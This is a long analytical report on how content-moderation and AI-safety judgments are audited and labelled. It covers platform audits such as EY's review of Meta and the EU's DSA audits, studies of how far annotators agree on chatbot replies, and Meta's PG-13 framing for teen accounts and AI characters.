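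Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* includes an opinion that EY signed on 6 May 2022. EY examined two claims by Meta's management. The first was that Meta had effective controls over how it prepared the report, meaning internal checks that would, for example, stop an analyst from counting the same removal twice. The second was that Meta had calculated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to its own stated definitions. The figures covered prevalence (the share of views that go to violating content), the number of posts Meta acted on, the share of those posts it found before any user reported them, and the numbers appealed and restored. EY concluded that both claims were fairly stated "in all material respects".

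EY did not check whether Meta had labelled any post correctly. It wrote that it gave no opinion or assurance on Meta's policies, or on how Meta identified, labelled and acted on posts under them. Meta reported, for example, that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. EY's opinion is good evidence that Meta calculated this percentage correctly from its labels, but Meta's own labellers decided which posts counted as hate speech. If they had missed half of the hate speech in their samples, the true figure would have been 0.04% to 0.06%, and EY's opinion would still have been correct.

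Meta says in an appendix that, to guard against bad labels, at least two people label every prevalence sample and a third breaks any tie. EY stated that it had not examined this appendix, the part of the document that matters most to anyone who doubts the labels. EY also warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring can give materially different results.

The audited counts are still useful. Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of content as hate speech that quarter and restored 293,000, or about 1.7%. Like successful appeals, restorations suggest a minimum error rate, though Meta may have removed some of those posts in an earlier quarter. On Instagram, Meta acted on 5.5 million pieces of violent and graphic content and restored 2.5 million, while on Facebook it acted on 25.2 million and restored only 6,100. A single software fault might explain most of the Instagram restorations,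 but readers can't tell, because EY's job was to confirm the count.

### Labels that advertisers can rely on

Advertisers don't want their products to appear beside content such as beheading videos, and they have persuaded platforms to accept outside checks. The Media Rating Council, an American industry body that accredits audience measurement, also accredits platforms for "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. YouTube was the first platform to earn this accreditation, according to Google's *YouTube achieves MRC brand safety milestone*. By June 2026 YouTube had held the accreditation for six years running and extended it to short videos (Google's *YouTube earns industry's first MRC accreditation for short-form video*). The council has also accredited Facebook's and Instagram's feeds (MediaPost's *MRC Re-Accredits Facebook 'Brand Safety,' Accredits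 Instagram's For First Time*).

The categories of unsuitable content come from the Brand Safety Floor, which platforms and advertisers drew up together. YouTube's software classifies each video against Google's advertising policies, which Google says match the Floor closely. Human raters review many of the videos, and their decisions train the software. To measure how often the system fails, five days a week Google draws 1,000 ad impressions (single showings of an ad) at random, and trained raters judge the video each ad ran on.

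Advertiser safety error rate = impressions on unsafe videos / all impressions in the sample

Google averages 60 days of samples, or 60,000 impressions, and reports an error rate under 1%. It promises to notify clients if the rate exceeds 1%, and in late 2025 it reported that this had not happened in the previous 12 months. This system is the closest existing case of certified harm labels, because the categories are in writing, the sample is random, and the formula and the tolerated error are public.

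Google doesn't publish the exact rate, but it says the margin of error is 5% to 10% of the measured value. With 60,000 impressions and a rate of 1%, the usual formula gives a margin of about 8%. The margin widens as the rate falls and passes 10% at a rate of about 0.64%. If Google uses this formula, YouTube's rate is therefore probably between 0.6% and 1%. A margin of 5% would need a rate of about 2.5%, however, so the published range may be loose. The alarm is also slow because the average covers a long period. If the true rate doubled overnight from 0.7% to 1.4%, the average would take 26 sampling days, or more than five weeks, to pass 1%.

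Google's "99% brand safe" figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because most videos are harmless. Suppose 3% of impressions would fall on unsafe videos if YouTube let advertisements run on everything. YouTube would then be 97% brand safe without any screening, and an error rate of 0.9% would mean that its screening missed about three in ten of the unsafe impressions.

YouTube's error rate counts only advertisements that run on unsuitable videos. If YouTube wrongly refuses advertisements on a war documentary, the film-maker loses income but the rate doesn't change. YouTube could therefore lower the rate by refusing advertisements on anything doubtful. Meta's precision measure counts wrongful removals but not the posts Meta should have removed and missed. A certifier of harm judgments would need to measure both kinds of error.

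The raters who decide which impressions were errors also follow Google's policies. An auditor hired by the council checks the system against industry guidelines, but according to Google's help page, the audit does not cover the Community Guidelines, which determine what is allowed on YouTube. This seems inconsistent with Google's first announcement, which said the audit had reviewed those policies. The auditor may have read them without evaluating them.

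The council also accredits companies that label other people's videos. In January 2026 its chief executive, Ivie (2026), wrote to Zefr to accredit its "content labelling" of English-language YouTube videos. He explained that accreditation means Zefr's statistics comply with the industry's published standards and with Zefr's own descriptions of its procedures, given in its manuals and its answers to the council's questionnaire. The letter gives no error rate, so advertisers can't learn from it how often Zefr's labels are wrong.

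This arrangement avoids the hardest question about harm because it has to satisfy only advertisers. On YouTube, advertisers can choose among three levels of caution, and a brewery and a toy company can choose differently without either being wrong. The American film board keeps its task manageable in a similar way, by predicting what parents think. Neither system has to satisfy the people it restricts, such as those whose videos lose advertising or teenagers kept out of an R-rated film.

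### An international standard without a certificate

Social media companies had no common standard for running moderation until June 2025, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 25389. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group of technology companies, wrote the text, and a joint committee of the two standards bodies adopted it. The standard, ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025), groups its recommendations under five commitments:

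- **Product development:** considering risks when designing a product.
- **Product governance:** having a process for making the rules.
- **Product enforcement:** applying them.
- **Product improvement:** learning from results and changing practice.
- **Product transparency:** telling people about the rules and how the company enforces them.

A company first chooses which product to assess, then determines the depth of the assessment (level 1, 2 or 3) from its own size and the product's impact. The level does not rate the quality of the company's practices. The assessors gather information, identify risks, assess and test the company's practices, and report on how maturely it carries out the commitments.

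The company doesn't have to show the report to anyone, because the standard is for internal use and does not cover public reporting. Unlike ISO 9001, it is also not a management system standard, so a platform that follows it does not earn a comparable certificate. An outsider could in principle attest that a platform had followed the recommendations, but they are too loose for this to tell users much.

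The framework is deliberately loose. ISO/IEC argue that a practice that works for one service may not suit another, and that highly prescriptive approaches are likely to be too broad or too narrow. The framework therefore consists almost entirely of broad standards rather than specific rules. This suits a document meant to cover both a dating app and a video site, but two companies could meet the same commitment in such different ways that comparing them would be pointless.

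Tews (2026), in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, argues that companies and governments need a standard so that they use the same terms instead of adopting conflicting versions of their own. The framework probably helps with that, since a regulator in Dublin and a manager in California can at least use "enforcement" to mean the same part of the work. ISO/IEC also list the standard at no charge.

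### Europe's compulsory audits

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty in the Act, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). The European Commission's rules call for a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute, so a negative opinion means the auditor is confident but not certain that the platform failed to comply. The rules also set a "materiality threshold", so one late notice among millions need not count as a failure.

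In 2024 auditors reported on 19 services, and only Wikipedia's report contained no negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornographic site, received the only fully positive opinion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

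Nearly every platform received a negative overall opinion, yet only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before. A few failures were evidently enough to make a whole report negative. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, describes steady improvement.

The opinions depended heavily on whether the duty came with a clear test.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
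|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what was decided about a post they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Tell people promptly what was decided about their complaint | 57% | 19% | 24% | 0% |
| Assess the service's risks to society each year | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can tell that a platform sent a notice late by comparing its date with the date of the decision, but there is no comparable test for whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on elections or public health. Auditors rarely failed platforms on the duties about risk, and mostly added comments instead. It seems unlikely that this is because platforms are better at protecting elections than at sending notices.

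Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that auditors in the first round checked whether each platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a measure against it. The Act also requires a fresh assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Finding a breach of this duty would have required auditors to decide what counts as critical. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out an assessment, which left the platforms to define the standard that auditors would later apply to them.

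The duty to apply content rules diligently, objectively and proportionately is the closest to harm judgments. KPMG reports that every platform met it, and that auditors relied mostly on the processes and controls they had tested for other duties. Sound controls make fair decisions more likely, but they are only indirect evidence of them. An auditor who had reassessed 500 randomly chosen removals would have had much better grounds for deciding whether the platform had met the duty.

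Auditors also disagreed about what to do when the Commission was already investigating a platform. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised them to withhold an opinion in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. For this reason, auditors in the first round gave no opinion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the platforms that had given the Commission most cause for concern. Albert thinks the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

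FTI Consulting, which audited X, ignored the advice and gave negative opinions. X told FTI that it had separately assessed its data-related risks, but could not produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people, and it had considered how this reduced risk but not how it might add to it. Even FTI's audit left gaps, because X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) omits every duty for which the evidence was too thin to support any level of assurance.

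X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the second round, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect auditors' independence. But a platform that can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one has considerable influence over its audit results.

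BDO gave X a negative opinion overall because so many investigations were open, although KPMG found no negative opinion on any single duty. Facebook and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Auditors, like reviewers, can reach different verdicts on similar facts, and nobody has measured how often they do.

### Whether certifying the process is enough

The case for process certificates is strongest where people disagree about harm. Two auditors with opposite views on hate speech can still agree that a platform sent its notices late or counted some removals twice, without having to decide which posts are hateful. This matters most when the law requires the audit, because an auditor who ruled on individual posts under government authority would look much like a censor.

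In her 2022 *Harvard Law Review* article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Evelyn Douek makes a broader argument for examining process. She thinks regulators focus too much on individual posts and appeals, when a company's earlier choices about how to design and run its system shape millions of decisions. On this view, an auditor does more good by finding that a company lets its lobbyists influence moderation than an appeals body does by restoring a hundred photographs.

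Critics reply that a platform can pass an audit even if its rules are bad, and Facebook's old hate-speech rule, which protected white men but not black children, suggests they are right. An auditor with EY's brief could have confirmed that Facebook counted its removals correctly and had no reason to mention the rule. Albert adds that even a critical audit such as FTI's may entrench procedural measures and weaken real accountability, because it reduces new social and technical problems to a checklist of documents and internal controls.

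A process certificate shouldn't be read as a certificate of safety, but it is still useful. People need an accurate count of Meta's removals to argue sensibly about whether it removes too much. A process audit could also go further than EY's did without asking the auditor to rule on values. The auditor could require the platform to have outsiders relabel a sample of its decisions under the platform's own rules, check that the sample was fair, and publish how often the two sets of labels matched.

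A purely random sample would contain too few cases of a rare harm. At Meta's reported prevalence, only two or three of every 10,000 views on Facebook would be of hate speech. The auditor would instead need several hundred posts that the platform had labelled as hate speech and several hundred that it had considered and left up. This test would expose careless labelling, but it would not have exposed the rule on black children, because careful outsiders following Facebook's policy would have left the same posts up.

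## How AI responses are labelled and how far annotators agree, 2020 to 2026

AI developers routinely pay people to judge a chatbot's replies before release, and increasingly they have another model do it. An auditor who relabelled a sample of a platform's decisions would be doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

### How a reply gets its label

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has had a terrible week and asks whether she can take sleeping tablets with wine. The developer records the chatbot's reply or has the chatbot write two. Several annotators then independently read the prompt and reply alongside a guideline. Depending on the task, each annotator labels the reply safe or unsafe, scores it from 1 to 5, or picks the better of the two replies. The developer combines these judgments by majority vote or averaging.

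Developers use the combined label in filters and test sets, and they can also use it to train a reward model that predicts the annotators' verdicts. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during training, which gradually shifts the chatbot towards replies the annotators would have liked.

Replies need their own labels, even when the prompts have been labelled. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels for prompts with labels for whole exchanges and found only weak agreement, mostly because models had given safe replies to malicious prompts.

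### From comparing replies to written policies

In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained a model to write summaries by having people choose between two at a time, and choosing between replies became the usual way to train chatbots. In 2022, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, released a large collection of conversations, each with two replies that crowd workers had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness.

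Comparing two responses is attractive because nobody has to define harm. Most people could say which of two answers about sleeping tablets is worse, even if they couldn't say what makes an answer harmful. But the better answer may still be dangerous, and without a stated requirement, a certifier has nothing to check the choice against.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that annotators agreed no more when comparing replies than when scoring them, although developers have also assumed that comparison is more reliable. The study used 720 of Anthropic's conversations, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. The annotators were 33 computer-science students, two per item, who scored each reply for quality and, at a different time, chose between the two. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements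 less than large ones, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons.

The students were not very consistent with themselves either. When the same student judged the same pair in both formats, the results matched 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing directly between the replies (59%). Only about a quarter of the items that were contentious in one format were contentious in the other, so a developer can't assume a fixed set of hard cases to pass to experts. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, and a detailed guideline about harm might have produced more consistent answers.

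Developers have since written such guidelines. Oesterling and colleagues cite Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, long documents that set out how a model should behave. Language models now apply written policies to many of the replies that crowd workers would once have judged, though comparisons remain common in training. However, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two widely used collections of labelled replies, come with "safe" and "unsafe" labels but no detailed guidelines.

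### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Annotators should be most likely to agree when they are experts and have a detailed guideline. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, used both. The researchers wrote prompts about conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying the severity of the problem and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a written rubric, then separately scored all 360 replies without knowing which model had written them. They gave each reply eight scores from 1 to 5, for qualities such as empathy, the severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply explained an AI's limits.

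The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or error. Researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists reached 0.30 for active listening, 0.19 for severity of harm, 0.16 for likelihood of harm and 0.09 for boundaries.

Disagreement also depended on what a bad reply might do.

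| Risk in the reply | Average disagreement, in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Reinforces hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supports suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supports self-harm | 0.566 |
| Colludes with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforces hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourages avoidance | 0.492 |
| Supports continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforces obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforces distorted body image | 0.469 |
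| Punishes ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues write in their abstract that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although their table puts hallucinations very slightly higher. Either way, disagreement was greatest where a bad reply could do the most harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is small, at 0.14 points, but is unlikely to be due to chance.

The harm figures warrant more caution than the paper shows. On the rubric's severity scale, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest about empathy and boundaries gave an average severity score of 4.73, apparently judging most replies close to harmless, but the paper reads the scale backwards and concludes that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. If nearly every reply scores 4 or 5, the scores vary so little that small differences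 of opinion are enough to lower the intraclass correlation, much as rare harm lowers kappa. The psychiatrists typically disagreed about severity by just under half a point. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that one psychiatrist often saw a deadly reply where another saw a safe one.

The psychiatrists had a real disagreement about boundaries. The strictest wanted each reply to say explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that this second psychiatrist scored 4, the strictest scored 163 a 2. The two scores for those 163 replies average to 3, a score that neither psychiatrist gave them.

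In interviews afterwards, each described a coherent approach. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never seek help. The strictest thought that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and that a chatbot which can't identify its reader should be explicit about what it is.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have helped the experts agree, because one of them would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. That is too pessimistic if the aim is only consistent scoring. The rubric's author could add "Give no more than 2 unless the reply says it is an AI", and all three psychiatrists could apply it, including the one who found it needlessly strict. Every day, Facebook's reviewers applied rules they disliked. But the new rule would not settle whether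 telling a suicidal person that she is talking to a machine helps her.

### What an average can and can't do

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari says that averaging doesn't reach the truth when experts disagree, whether there are three of them or 1,000. Hiring more psychiatrists may therefore not solve the problem. Her team also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, though the article gives no figures for the split.

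More raters do make an average more repeatable. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the usual formula for the average of *k* raters is:

Reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Across all eight qualities, a single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.269. The formula gives 0.525 for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings, which matches the paper's figure, and 0.79 for the average of ten. If other psychiatrists differ as these three did, two separate panels of ten would produce quite similar averages, and most researchers would call that reliability excellent.

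Averaging can fix inconsistency, but Jafari is right that it can't show a developer which psychiatrist to believe. An average is a good estimate of what psychiatrists think on the whole, just as an American film rating is a forecast of what most parents think. But if a developer averages a 2 and a 4, it is a mistake to treat the resulting 3 as a fact about the reply.

### Agreement depends on the harm and the model

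Other studies of harmfulness have found much higher agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.69 for those from Pixtral 12B, made by the French company Mistral. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covered eight model releases and found that raters agreed less about GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models than about GPT-4o. Most disagreements were by a single step on the scale.

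How much the psychiatrists disagreed also varied by chatbot, and GPT-5's replies divided them most on boundaries. A developer therefore can't assume that agreement measured on one model will hold for the next. Film raters can practise for years on broadly similar films, but a new version of a chatbot can refuse, hedge or change the subject differently, leaving annotators with kinds of reply that their guideline doesn't cover.

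Agreement varies even more between kinds of harm. For *DisaBench* (2026), annotators judged whether AI replies were harmful to disabled people. They agreed on 382 of 525 replies (73%), but average kappa was only 0.31. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. Kappa was 0.18 for erasure and only 0.09, barely better than chance, for pity. This fits the pattern in hate-speech labelling, where people agree more readily when the harm is explicit in the text. A reply that tells a wheelchair user it is inspiring that she does her own shopping contains no slur or false statement, so an annotator has to infer the condescension.

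The four annotators who rated *DisaBench*'s prompts gave different scores, with medians from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. A certifier could probably attest to such a ranking with some confidence, but would find it harder to certify the point on the scale where "safe" ends.

The position of that point affects published safety figures. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people and a language model labelled 1,050 pairs of prompts and replies. All three gave the same label to 90% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.72, which is good for this field. Yet one person marked 161 pairs (15%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (10%), so the harm rate a developer reported would depend on whose labels it used.

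The model marked 163, almost the same number as the first annotator. It agrees well with only one of the two annotators, but the paper concludes that it agrees with people well enough to label the rest of the collection. If the researchers had chosen a model that resembled the other annotator, they might have reported noticeably lower rates of harm for every chatbot in the study.

### Unclear rules and different values

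Annotators' backgrounds explain some of these differences. The 350 chatbot conversations on which experts and the public often disagreed, including the one about fireworks, come from DICES, a dataset Google researchers published in 2023. In these conversations, people raised sensitive topics with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Annotators from several racial and ethnic groups each rated every conversation. A later analysis found that white men were more likely to rate conversations safe, while Latino and multiracial annotators rated more of them unsafe.

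Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had GPT-4 rate the same conversations. Its safe-or-unsafe ratings matched the annotators' average more closely than 81% of the individual annotators' ratings did. But how closely annotators matched GPT-4 often varied as much within a demographic group as across the whole pool. A developer therefore can't rely on one Latina annotator to represent how Latina annotators in general judge safety.

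GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. On this evidence, a model can approximate average opinion fairly well but can't identify the differences within it. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might do better.

GPT-4's disagreements with the majority of annotators followed a pattern. GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most annotators called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given bland advice on topics such as health, law or relationships. It failed 21 that most annotators passed, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark or hadn't objected to one. This looks like a difference in values, but it could equally be a difference in instructions. Google didn't publish the annotators' guidelines in full, and annotators may have been told to treat all advice as risky.

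Oesterling and colleagues, most of them at Apple, developed a way to investigate such differences without asking annotators to explain themselves, since people often can't say accurately why they made a decision. It builds a small model of each annotator:

1. Compile a list of things a conversation might contain, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. The list records facts, not whether they are harmful.
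2. Have software mark which of them appear in each conversation.
3. Find a short set of rules that predicts one annotator's labels, for example "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject".
4. Compare that annotator's rules with someone else's, or with rules fitted to the expert gold labels.

To check the method, researchers told GPT-4o to label as if weapons were safe, and then as if drugs were safe. The fitted rules correctly showed which instruction GPT-4o had followed.

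On DICES, the method picked out annotators who had misunderstood the task and were judging the user as well as the chatbot. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about something nasty. The experts had passed these replies, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case. Groups of annotators also differed. For example, when a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call that reply unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

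These models help find where annotators disagree but, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, they don't establish why. A researcher still has to decide whether the rule about changing the subject reflects a gap in the policy or a belief that silence condones a lie. The rules are also incomplete. They predicted between 71% and 91% of labels correctly, but on WildGuardMix they identified only 48% to 62% of the replies labelled "unsafe". Each example of a difference between groups seems to rest on one conversation.

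A developer could distinguish unclear rules from different values more directly by asking every annotator both whether each reply breaks the policy and whether they think it is harmful. Suppose the developer then adds a sentence to the policy allowing the chatbot to change the subject. If annotators now agree more about which replies break the policy, the policy had been unclear. If they still disagree about which replies are harmful, redrafting the policy will not resolve that disagreement.

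### Models that read the rulebook

Many developers now use specialised models as annotators, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, each trained to detect a particular set of harms. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran all three on the same replies. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66, while the other two pairs had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, and more about chemical weapons and explosives. The three models were trained on different definitions of harm, which partly explains the disagreement.

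General-purpose language models also label replies differently from one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five of them label BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons, and any two differed on 10% to 20% of the items, even when the same company had made both. A developer who switched from one model to another would change thousands of labels even if the policy stayed the same.

To change what a fixed filter detects, a developer usually has to collect new labels and retrain it. Some newer models instead take the policy as input each time they label something. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and gives its reasoning along with the verdict. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model, also called CoPE, that works the same way but gives only a verdict. Dave Willner had earlier written most of Facebook's 2009 rulebook.

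A model trained on much of the internet has already learned what hate speech looks like, so it can label most posts correctly without reading the policy. CoPE's training prevented this by repeatedly pairing the same texts with different policies and different correct labels, so the model had to read the policy to choose the right label. For example, a post saying that people from a certain country are terrible drivers would violate a broad policy that bans all negative generalisations about nationalities, but not a narrow one that bans only threats of violence. Each subject had five policies, ranging from permissive to strict. Some subjects also had variants with small changes, such as removing one group from the protected list.

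The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the makers had a language model paraphrase a draft policy. An automated labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same texts. Where the labels differed, people looked at the text, chose the more faithful reading and clarified the draft. They repeated this until the two versions produced nearly the same labels.

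CoPE was tested on texts and policies kept out of its training. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of violations the model catches) and is low if either is low.

| Content | CoPE's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, makers' own set | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside set | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

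These are strong results for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, even though GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-4o caught only 17% of the harassment violations, though everything it flagged as harassment was a violation.

How far the scores can be trusted depends on where the correct labels came from. For the makers' own sets, the automated tool labelled each text under two wordings, and people reviewed only the texts where the two labels differed. If the tool made the same mistake both times, nobody checked it and the wrong label was treated as correct. CoPE learned from labels made by the same process, so it could be scored as correct for repeating the tool's errors. On the outside set, where CoPE had no such advantage, it only tied with GPT-4o.

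The makers also left out anything that would require a model to infer an author's intentions or judge whether a claim is true. They wanted policies that people would apply almost identically, and they say that highly subjective categories may never qualify. CoPE is therefore good evidence that a small model can follow rules, at least in English, but it provides little evidence about whether one can apply standards. The training data probably would not have included a policy against replies that "fail to take a user's distress seriously".

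Clear wording doesn't guarantee consistent labels either. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that small changes in a developer's prompt wording can change a language model's moderation decisions, and that two otherwise identical classifiers can disagree because their training started from different random numbers. A certifier of such a system could borrow the makers' own method of rewording the policy and running the model again, then publish the share of labels that changed.

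### Noise or information

Many engineers treat disagreement among annotators as noise that a developer can remove with more labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) offers some support for this view. Its annotators judged prompts that a strong filter had got wrong, so most cases were borderline, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.55. Yet training a classifier on their combined labels, instead of the labels that came with the data, raised its average F1 on other tests from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, and someone also had to choose the labels for those tests.

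Other researchers think the disagreement is worth keeping. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 637 people rated AI-generated images for harm and left 5,372 optional comments. Many comments raised concerns outside the set categories of bias, violence and sexual content, such as a distorted face that frightened someone or red paint that looked like blood. Annotators also rated the images as more harmful to other people than to themselves, so if they are asked only "Is this harmful?", each of them has to decide whose harm to count.

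If the same people label the same reply twice, they will often contradict themselves if their disagreement is noise, but each will repeat their answer if it reflects their values. By that test, much of the disagreement among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students looks like noise, although the two formats may have brought out different aspects of quality. The strict psychiatrist, who gave 92% of the replies the same score for boundaries and could explain why, was applying a principle. Developers could run the test cheaply by putting a few already labelled replies back in each annotator's queue, but they would have to keep each person's labels, which many now discard after the vote.

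## Film ratings and independent review applied to AI, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 Meta tried to explain its chatbot policy for teenagers to the public with the PG-13 film rating, which American parents have known since 1984.

### Instagram's PG-13 setting

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that Instagram accounts for teenagers would be "guided by the PG-13 rating". It put users under 18 into the new setting automatically and let them leave only with a parent's permission. The setting covered posts and, as TechRepublic's *Instagram Adds PG-13 Filters to Boost Teen Safety* reported at the time, Meta's AI tools. Meta's own announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), confirms this, though Meta has since reworded it. In the current wording, AIs should not give teenagers replies "that would feel out of place in a movie rated for ages 13+".

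Meta could not simply copy the film board's criteria, so it wrote its own rules and borrowed some of the board's ideas. A PG-13 film normally has at most one F-word, but an Instagram video can last a few seconds, so allowing one per video would let a teenager hear the word hundreds of times in an evening. Jacobs and Holtermann (2026), in *How Instagram’s ‘PG-13’ branding for teens unraveled*, report that Meta chose to leave up videos containing the word but stop recommending them to teenagers. Meta was stricter than the film board about stunts. Tom Cruise can ride a motorcycle off a cliff in a PG-13 film, but Instagram avoids recommending a video of an amateur trick that a teenager might copy. Meta also already hid some kinds of near-nudity and violence that PG-13 films can show.

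The film criteria seem to have contributed even less to the rules for AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Mosseri and Wang (2025) explain in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that Meta limited teenagers to characters that talk about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and not romance. It also designed the characters to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. PG-13 films often include romance, so the rule against it can't have come from the film criteria. Meta was presumably worried that a teenager might fall in love with a character, which is a different problem from seeing romance on screen. In January 2026 Meta announced that it was pausing teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version, though its general AI assistant stayed available.

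Meta tested its setting for posts by asking parents around the world to judge real Instagram posts, and it collected more than 3 million ratings. The film board's published surveys have not tested film ratings this way. In September 2025, Meta had parents in the United States and Britain review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by most parents.

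That figure is encouraging but easy to overinterpret. A post would count as appropriate even if 45% of parents objected to it. The parents also saw only posts that Instagram had recommended. *Instagram’s Borrowed Credibility*, a critique by the American consumer group Public Knowledge, points out that surveys of this kind can't show what the filter removed, or whether it hid too much. Meta's announcement gives no comparable figure for its AI's replies.

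### The film association's objection

The Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 trademark, objected within hours. In its *MPA Statement on Instagram Using the PG-13 Rating* (2025), chairman Charles Rivkin complained that Meta hadn't contacted the association and called any claimed connection with film ratings inaccurate. Two weeks later the association's lawyer sent a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that Meta "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the rating system (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*).

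TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’* quotes the Motion Picture Association's main argument. Film ratings come from a group of parents who watch the whole film and weigh its content in context. Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated tools, so in the association's view Meta's restrictions "literally cannot be 'guided by'" a PG-13 rating. The association's lawyer also wrote that if parents were unhappy with Meta's automated decisions, they would start to doubt film ratings too. The worry had some basis, because researchers had reported that year that sexual content and posts about self-harm still reached Teen Accounts. Meta said their report misrepresented its work.

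Meta replied that it had never claimed the film board would assess Instagram posts. It said that parents already knew what PG-13 meant, and that it wanted to give them a better idea of what their children would see. It also argued that its use of the term was nominative fair use, which means using a trademark to refer to the owner's own product. In an Ipsos survey of 1,000 American parents, commissioned by Meta, 90% said the new settings would make it easier to understand what their teenager was likely to see.

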